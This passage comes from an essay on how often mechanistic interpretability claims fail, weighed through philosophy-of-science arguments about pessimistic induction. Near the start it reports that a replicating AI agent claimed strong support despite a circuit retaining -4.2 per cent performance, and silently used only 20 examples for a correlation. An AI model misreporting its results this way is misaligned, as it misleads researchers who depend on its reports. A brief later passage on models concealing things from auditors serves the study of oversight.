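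The errors in the replications mostly concerned the agent's own work, and the two described here do not count against the original claims. In the indirect object task, the agent found a circuit that kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still reported that the result strongly supported the hypothesis. The original circuit had kept 87 per cent, so the agent had evidently found the wrong components. In a task about acronyms, the agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest. The correlation on the full set was 0.72.

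Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent declared success on the indirect object task because it remembered the published conclusion from its training. If so, agents will tend to confirm famous claims whatever their experiments show, and a failure rate based on the agents' reports would be too low.

The human projects had different faults. One paper on removing concepts from language models reported probing experiments and tests against attacks, but the code for both was missing from its release. Another project, on how models keep track of characters' beliefs, included a file that would not open. These faults prevent others from checking a result, but they do not show that it is wrong. Working code is also not enough to show that a claim is right. The edits made by ROME, one of the ten human projects, succeed without revealing where a model stores a fact.

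The evaluating agent performed reasonably well. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that human judges found, reported 51 that they did not, and agreed with them on more than 80 per cent of items. But the judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge.

Wang and colleagues, who built the database of 13,000 documents, gave their agents only the central claim of each of 16 recent papers and had them design an experiment to test it. Human experts gave the best system between 83.3 and 92.2 per cent for the quality of its data, design, execution and analysis. These scores do not measure how many of the 16 claims held up, and an agent that failed to reproduce a result could still score well if it gave a plausible reason for the difference.

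### What a proper estimate would need

To estimate a credible failure rate, researchers would first need a sampling frame, a list of all the claims the rate is meant to cover. The database of 13,000 documents could serve as a first version. Researchers would draw papers from it at random and then draw one claim from each. They would need separate samples for different kinds of evidence, because readers could learn little about either saliency maps or circuits from a single figure that combined them. It also matters whether a claim reports a positive or a null result. *The Quantification of Replicability* mentions a 2021 project in which only 40 per cent of 97 positive results replicated, while null results replicated considerably more often.

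Before testing each claim, the researchers would then register a precise statement of the claim, the models and inputs it covers, and the results that would count against it. Otherwise, whoever does the retest can determine the verdict by choosing the scope afterwards. For example, the original label for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small counts as standing if it was meant to cover only sentences about Mary and John, but as narrowed if it was meant as a full account of the head.

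They would grade the outcomes as refuted, narrowed, not unique, or standing, and publish all four counts. Replication projects in other fields have found that the rate depends heavily on what counts as a successful replication, and separate counts would let readers apply their own standard. Lan and colleagues sketch a system that grades interpretability claims from A to E, and a tool in which a language model checks whether the written account of a circuit contains evidence for each item on a list of standards. This would rate the evidence that a paper presents, which would help sort claims before a retest but could not replace the retest.

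Some retests would be impossible because code or models are missing. The researchers would have to report these cases instead of dropping them, because each untested claim could be true or false. If they could not test 20 claims out of 100, they could only narrow the sample's failure rate to a range 20 percentage points wide. They could also mix in some networks with known mechanisms and some with random weights, without telling the people doing the retests which were which. They could then measure how often the retests reject true claims and accept false ones.

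The work would be considerable but feasible. Bai and colleagues' judges took an average of 3.35 hours to go through a human project with their checklist. At that speed, 100 projects would take one person about two months of full-time work, not counting any new experiments.

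## Whether past failure predicts future failure

Even with an exact failure rate for past claims, a pessimist could estimate how many current claims are false only by assuming that past and current claims are alike. Philosophers have argued about that assumption since Laudan's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some realists call the pessimist's argument a fallacy, and others argue that enough of the old theories survived to justify optimism about the new ones. Several of these replies depend on quantities that historians of science cannot measure, such as how often a false theory succeeds. Interpretability researchers can measure some of these quantities by building networks in which there is nothing to find.

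### How many candidates were true to begin with

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that realists need not dispute Laudan's history. Success can be a reliable sign of truth even if most successful past theories were false, provided that true theories were rare then. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explained the point with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. If the disease is so rare that one person in 1,000 has it, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, even though the test is good.

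The same arithmetic applies to interpretability. Suppose that researchers consider 1,000 candidate claims and that 90 per cent of the true ones pass their test:

| True candidates | False candidates that pass | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 40% | 10% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 5% | 5% | 45 | about 48 | 49% |

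If researchers have become better at guessing, the share of a field's accepted claims that are right could rise from one third to 86 per cent without any change in its test. But the share of candidates that are true (the base rate) can also fall. Automated tools now propose explanations in bulk, as GPT-4 did for neurons, and the last row shows that a stricter test may not make up for poorer candidates.

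Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, objects that nobody can calculate such figures for science as a whole, because it is unclear which false and unsuccessful theories to count. The count could include everything in the journals or only the proposals of eminent scientists. Part of the count is possible in interpretability, because a program that tries thousands of analyses of one task can record them all, but the ideas that a researcher drops after a quick look go unrecorded. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, defends realism by objecting that base-rate reasoning treats a theory as a random draw from a population, although scientists do not pick theories at random. Researchers do not pick interpretability claims at random either, so a claim with unusually good evidence may be much less likely to fail than the average claim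 in its field.

Lewis's reply has a bigger problem in interpretability, because it requires a reliable test and experiments have shown that some of the field's tests were unreliable. The failures of those tests can't be put down to a shortage of true hypotheses. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns about as often for arbitrary directions as for neurons. If candidates pass a test equally often whether or not there is anything special to find, passing is no evidence for them, and the share of true claims among the accepted ones is the base rate. Guided backpropagation has a similar fault, and so do automated label scores for sparse autoencoders on the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested.

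The reply works better for circuits. In the indirect object task, when the replacement signals came from another prompt, the more faithful of two circuits was usually the better one, so the faithfulness score is informative. But a network has an enormous number of possible circuits, and nearly all of them are wrong, so a search through enough of them will find many that pass by accident.

### Thirty discarded answers out of forty

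Marc Lange raised another objection in 2002. Saatsi illustrates it with a ten-member company board that has had 240 changes of personnel in ten years. A new member who concluded that most of the board will soon be gone could be wrong, because nine members may have sat there the whole time while the tenth seat changed hands 240 times.

The same can happen with theories. Suppose scientists have accepted one theory on each of nine questions and 31 theories in succession on a tenth. They have discarded 30 of their 40 theories, or 75 per cent, yet at least nine of the ten current theories may be true. Lange concluded that a pessimist needs the stronger premise that, at most times in the past, most of the theories accepted at the time were false.

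Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, answers that Laudan's examples of overturned theories come from many disciplines, not just a few unstable ones. Failures in interpretability are similarly widespread. Every kind of evidence, from saliency maps to formulas for small networks, has supported at least one general claim that later work refuted.

One can also test Lange's stronger premise at a particular moment, such as the start of 2018. Many researchers then believed that guided-backpropagation maps show why a network predicted a class, that attention weights explain its outputs, that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly reveal its meaning, and that networks depend most on their class-selective neurons. Later work refuted all four, at least as general rules. Researchers also had evidence that gradient maps help to locate objects, that AlexNet's units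 match human concepts better than random mixtures of them do, and that one neuron in OpenAI's review model tracks sentiment. These three claims have held up, although many other neurons in the review model were later found to track sentiment too.

Four of the seven well-known claims failed, which would satisfy Lange if the seven were a fair sample, but they are not. The difference between the failed and surviving claims is more informative. The four that failed were about what a kind of evidence reveals about networks in general, while the three that survived were measurements on particular networks.

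Saliency maps raise a related question about counting. Many of the methods calculate their maps from the same gradients, so one flaw can discredit a whole family. Statisticians have a standard correction for results that rise and fall together. If n results have an average correlation r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 18 methods and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 4.1. For estimating a failure rate, then, a family of related methods may count as little more than one failure.

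But a common cause also makes it easier to predict whether the next method in the family will fail. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to every complete and linear attribution method, including future ones. Someone who proposes another such method can't defend it by arguing that the earlier failures count as only one.

Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, defends this narrower kind of pessimism. His main example is John Ioannidis's study of 45 highly cited medical papers. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16 per cent of the original results and found effects less than half as large for another 16 per cent. Nobody had retested 24 per cent. If both groups count as failures, 41 per cent of the retested results failed. Ruhmkorff thinks this supports doubts about similar medical papers, partly because Ioannidis also identified causes of failure, such as small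 samples and searches through many variables. Doubts about neuron labels have the same kind of support, since we know that similar sentences lie close together in BERT and will produce a pattern in almost any direction.

Ruhmkorff denies that such local arguments together justify distrusting science in general, and he suspects that the general argument defeats itself because it relies on induction, one of the methods whose results it would have us distrust. A pessimist about all interpretability research has a similar difficulty, because the refutations are research claims too. For example, Adebayo and colleagues overstated how little guided backpropagation depends on the model, and critics found faults in Jain and Wallace's invented attention weights. If most claims in the field fail, we would expect many of the refutations to fail too. Someone who doubts only one method can avoid this difficulty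 by using a control that does not presuppose that method, such as a network with random weights.

### Picking out the parts that survive

Other realists accept that the old theories were false as wholes but defend parts of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* recounts John Worrall's 1989 argument that the form or structure of Fresnel's theory of light survived when James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced it. Physicists therefore kept more than Fresnel's successful predictions but less than his full account of the mechanism. According to Saatsi's summary, Stathis Psillos took a different approach in 1999, using case studies to identify the elements solely responsible for a theory's success and arguing that those elements agree with current science.

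Research on modular addition offers an example that fits Worrall's view. Researchers dispute whether networks compute the "clock" algorithm, but its formula reappears as a factor in the formula for the "pizza" algorithm. The claim that networks represent numbers with sine and cosine waves has held up better than the account of how they combine those waves.

The obvious worry is hindsight. After a theory has fallen, anyone can call the surviving parts essential. The reply is useful to a reader of current claims only if there is some way of identifying the durable parts in advance, and several original papers contained good clues:

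- Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps locate objects, and that finding stands. They did not test whether the network relied on the marked pixels.
- Bricken and colleagues claimed that features are easier to read than neurons, but took no position on whether a network is really composed of features. The modest claim has lasted, while the reading on which an autoencoder recovers the network's own list has not.
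- Wang and colleagues checked from the weights that name movers copy names, and only guessed at the purpose of the negative heads. The guess was the part that others revised.

In all three cases, a careful reader could have told on the day of publication which claims would last by asking which statement the experiment had directly tested. This rule has limits. Meng and colleagues tested their fact edits on thousands of examples, and the edits do work. But they mistakenly treated a successful edit as a test of where the model stores the fact, and other researchers had to show that these were separate questions. The rule also comes from cases whose outcome we already know. To test it fairly, someone would have to use it now to pick the claims in current papers that should last, then wait to see whether they do.

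Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind that helps show which parts of an overturned claim survive. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for the property of the input that it represents, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. OpenAI's review model certainly represents sentiment, so the claim about content stands, but the claim that one neuron is the vehicle needed correction. Similarly, GPT-2 XL has stored the Space Needle's location, whichever layers hold it. Claims about content are not always safer, though, since researchers studying BERT's neuron 221 knew exactly which vehicle they were examining and got its content wrong.

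### Manipulation as a sign of reality

In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that if experimenters can routinely use something to produce effects elsewhere, it exists, even if theories about it turn out to be false. His example was an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons onto a metal sphere, which he took as evidence that electrons are real. This position, called entity realism, is likely to appeal to people who have seen a model start to write about weddings after a researcher turned up a "wedding" feature.

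Changing a neural network's output by manipulating part of it isn't enough to show that an interpretation of that part is correct. Makelov and colleagues could change GPT-2's answer with a direction in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. ROME can write a new fact into almost any layer. Facts could also be edited using autoencoders with frozen random directions, though less well than with ordinary ones.

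These successes are less impressive than spraying electrons because of how researchers find what they manipulate. A training procedure can search a space with thousands of dimensions for a direction that produces the desired output. Since the search selects for the effect, the effect is poor evidence that the direction had a role before the search. Physicists did not find the electron through a similar search for a particle that would change the charge on a sphere.

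Hacking's criterion also requires the effects to occur in a domain that experimenters can investigate independently, and this part is more useful. Wang and colleagues came close to meeting this requirement when they used their account of the indirect object circuit to predict that an extra mention of Mary would make the model choose the wrong name. Anyone can count those errors without looking at the attention heads. The planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a weaker case, because the experimenters still put in a word and get the same word out, even if it comes out several words later.

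### Whether current methods are different

Past failures may be a poor guide to future ones because research has improved. Fahrbach notes that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and claims that practically all the most successful theories have been stable since then. The revolutions on Laudan's list belong to the small early part of science. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach (2014) adds that today's best theories have had far more predictive success than any of the refuted ones.

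Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls this kind of reply a tacit claim to epistemic privilege. If scientific output doubles every d years, the share of all work done in the last t years is

1 − 2^(−t/d)

which is the same at every date. Scientists in 1900 could have said with equal justice that most science was recent, and we know what happened to some of their theories. Fahrbach can reply that growth is only half of his argument, and that the other half, the stability of the theories, has to be true of the period in question.

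Most interpretability work is recent, but the field has not been stable in that time. If its output doubled every two years, which is a plausible rate, 80 per cent of it would date from the last 4.6 years. In those years sparse autoencoders went from a new idea to a main goal of Google DeepMind's interpretability team and then to a lower priority.

A more specific version of the reply is that current researchers intervene on networks, whereas earlier researchers looked at pictures. On this view, intervention-based claims form a new reference class, the group of past cases whose failure rate is used to predict a new case. But Radford and colleagues had already fixed the value of the sentiment neuron in 2017, and Morcos and colleagues were switching neurons off by 2018. Some intervention-based beliefs have also failed, including the beliefs that damage from removing a component measures its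 importance and that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored.

There may also be no single correct reference class. The rhyme-planning claim belongs to three, and the narrower ones contain more relevant cases but fewer of them. Interpretability claims as a whole are too broad a class to tell us much. Claims about learned features have a poor record on uniqueness, but that does not matter here because the rhyme-planning claim does not need a complete list of features. Claims supported by an edit at a distance are the best fit, but researchers have retested so few of them that the class has no useful failure rate.

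Encouragingly, the claims that had passed more demanding tests did better, as one would expect from Fahrbach's argument. Later work refuted the main claim for guided backpropagation, which rested largely on attractive maps. It mostly narrowed the indirect object circuit, which had passed several interventions. The modular addition formula, which had the most thorough evidence of the three, still stands for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. But this trend could be partly due to right-censoring, a problem Ruhmkorff mentions in the medical study, which ended before some of the later refutations could appear. Critics have had more than ten years to attack the first saliency maps but only about four to attack the indirect object circuit.

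Every generation of interpretability researchers has had some reason to think its own methods better. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons had several meanings, and some are now turning to transcoders because they were disappointed with sparse autoencoders. To answer Wray, they would have to name a relevant difference between their methods and the older ones. The best candidate is a test that the older methods failed and the newer ones pass. A saliency method whose maps change when the weights are scrambled passes one such test, which guided backpropagation failed. The method avoids that known failure but may still have others that nobody has thought of yet.

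### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford built his version of the historical argument around that possibility. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their best theories, including ones that the evidence of the time supported about as well and that later scientists accepted. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position. His argument rests on a limit in people's ability to imagine alternatives, which new instruments do not obviously remove, so it does not require a failure rate for theories.

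Ruhmkorff gives two replies. The first is that refuting theories can be a form of progress. If the first five suspects in a murder have alibis, Hercule Poirot does not infer that nobody did it. He becomes more suspicious of those who remain. This works only if the culprit is on the list, and Ruhmkorff describes the alternative with a leaky urn. The urn starts with 99 white balls, which stand for false theories, and one red ball, which stands for the true one. There is a 10 per cent chance that the red ball has leaked out. After i white balls have come out, the probability that the red ball is gone is

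0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (100 − i)/100)

This probability is 11 per cent after 10 white balls, 53 per cent after 90 and 92 per cent after 99. A long run of failures should eventually persuade Poirot that the murderer was never among his suspects. How soon depends on how likely he thought this at the start, and he cannot work out that starting probability from the history of failures alone.

His second reply is that Stanford's examples show, at most, that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist. They do not show that alternatives exist now, or that a scientific community, with many people looking, would miss them.

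Researchers have counted the rival readings of very small networks, which settles whether such rivals exist. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands for one XOR network. Elimination offers little hope here, because every reading has already passed the test, and rejecting 100 of them would barely shorten the list. Larger tasks may leave fewer rivals, but no comparable search is possible in a large language model.

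The research on modular addition fits Stanford's pattern more closely, because an explanation nobody had considered turned out to describe some networks better than the accepted one. It also supports Ruhmkorff's point about communities, since another group found the rival explanation within the year. That was feasible because the networks are small and take little compute to train, whereas few people can retrain a commercial language model to look for a second explanation of its behaviour.

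Stanford's argument fits other failures badly, because exposing them didn't require a new theory. Running guided backpropagation on a network with scrambled weights was enough to discredit it, and repeating the analysis on a different set of texts was enough to discredit the habit of labelling neurons by their strongest inputs. The researchers who relied on these methods lacked a control, which is much easier to supply than a theory nobody has thought of.

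Some of the alternatives may be compatible. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and accept different ones for different purposes. Biologists similarly describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the real one. This view resolves many apparent conflicts between broad and detailed descriptions, but not the XOR case, where two explanations at the same level of detail disagree about whether an intermediate step gives 1 or 0 for the same input.

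### Realists, pragmatists and single claims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the most ambitious of several possible responses to this record. They compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers must posit to explain what they see. They argue that a network's behaviour has an ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure, and that this explanation is unique. On their view, a published explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer, so matching the outputs is not enough.

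This definition gives researchers a clear standard for judging whether an explanation is right, and it would have ruled out several mistakes, such as accepting a circuit that gives the model's answers by another route. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compressed, meaning much shorter than the data they explain, and the two demands conflict. A reading of the XOR network in terms of true and false is short, but many such readings fit the activations. An explanation that reproduced every activation exactly would have far fewer alternatives, but it could be little more than a copy of the network.

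The comparison with particles also implies that features may turn out not to exist, since physicists posited caloric and the aether, too, as unseen entities to explain what they saw. Ayonrinde and Jaburi openly accept a further risk by relying on a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it, though they allow that a network may also memorise some answers or rely on a collection of crude shortcuts. The record of published claims has little bearing on the conjecture, which could be true even if every explanation so far were wrong.

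Pragmatists ask less of interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, favours measurable progress on practical problems over complete reverse engineering. Laudan's argument has no force against people who regard a feature only as a tool, because they never claimed it was real and have nothing to retract when it turns out to be one of many possible ones.

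People who claim only that a method is useful, not that its explanations are true, still need induction, because they must expect a method that worked on earlier models to work on later ones. Claims of usefulness have also failed, as when features did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. And some practical problems require a true explanation. If an auditor wants to know whether a model is concealing something, a method that has predicted ordinary behaviour well may fail if it is. Attention weights failed in this way once a developer had trained them to mislead.

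Potts's advice to proceed "claim by claim" is compatible with either position. One of his reasons is also an induction from past failures, in this case those of sceptics. He recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. This argument has the same weakness as a list of overturned theories, since people forget the fields that sceptics were right to dismiss. It is also about which fields deserve attention, and researchers in a promising field can still publish many false claims.

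Magnus and Callender offer a better reason. They distinguish wholesale arguments, which are about all or most successful theories, from retail arguments about one kind of thing, such as atoms or neutrinos. Wholesale arguments can't be settled because they need a base rate that nobody can find out independently. Retail arguments often need no base rate, and when they do, scientists can usually measure it. When physicists looked for the W particle, they had to know how often other processes would produce events that looked the same, and they could calculate this from theories they had tested separately. Interpretability researchers can use networks with random weights to measure how often a method finds a convincing feature where training has put none, and they can do this for the specific method and model in question.

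Retail arguments, which assess claims case by case, take time, and developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has checked most of the claims about it. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, partly to strengthen those tests and partly because he expects the tests to fail eventually.
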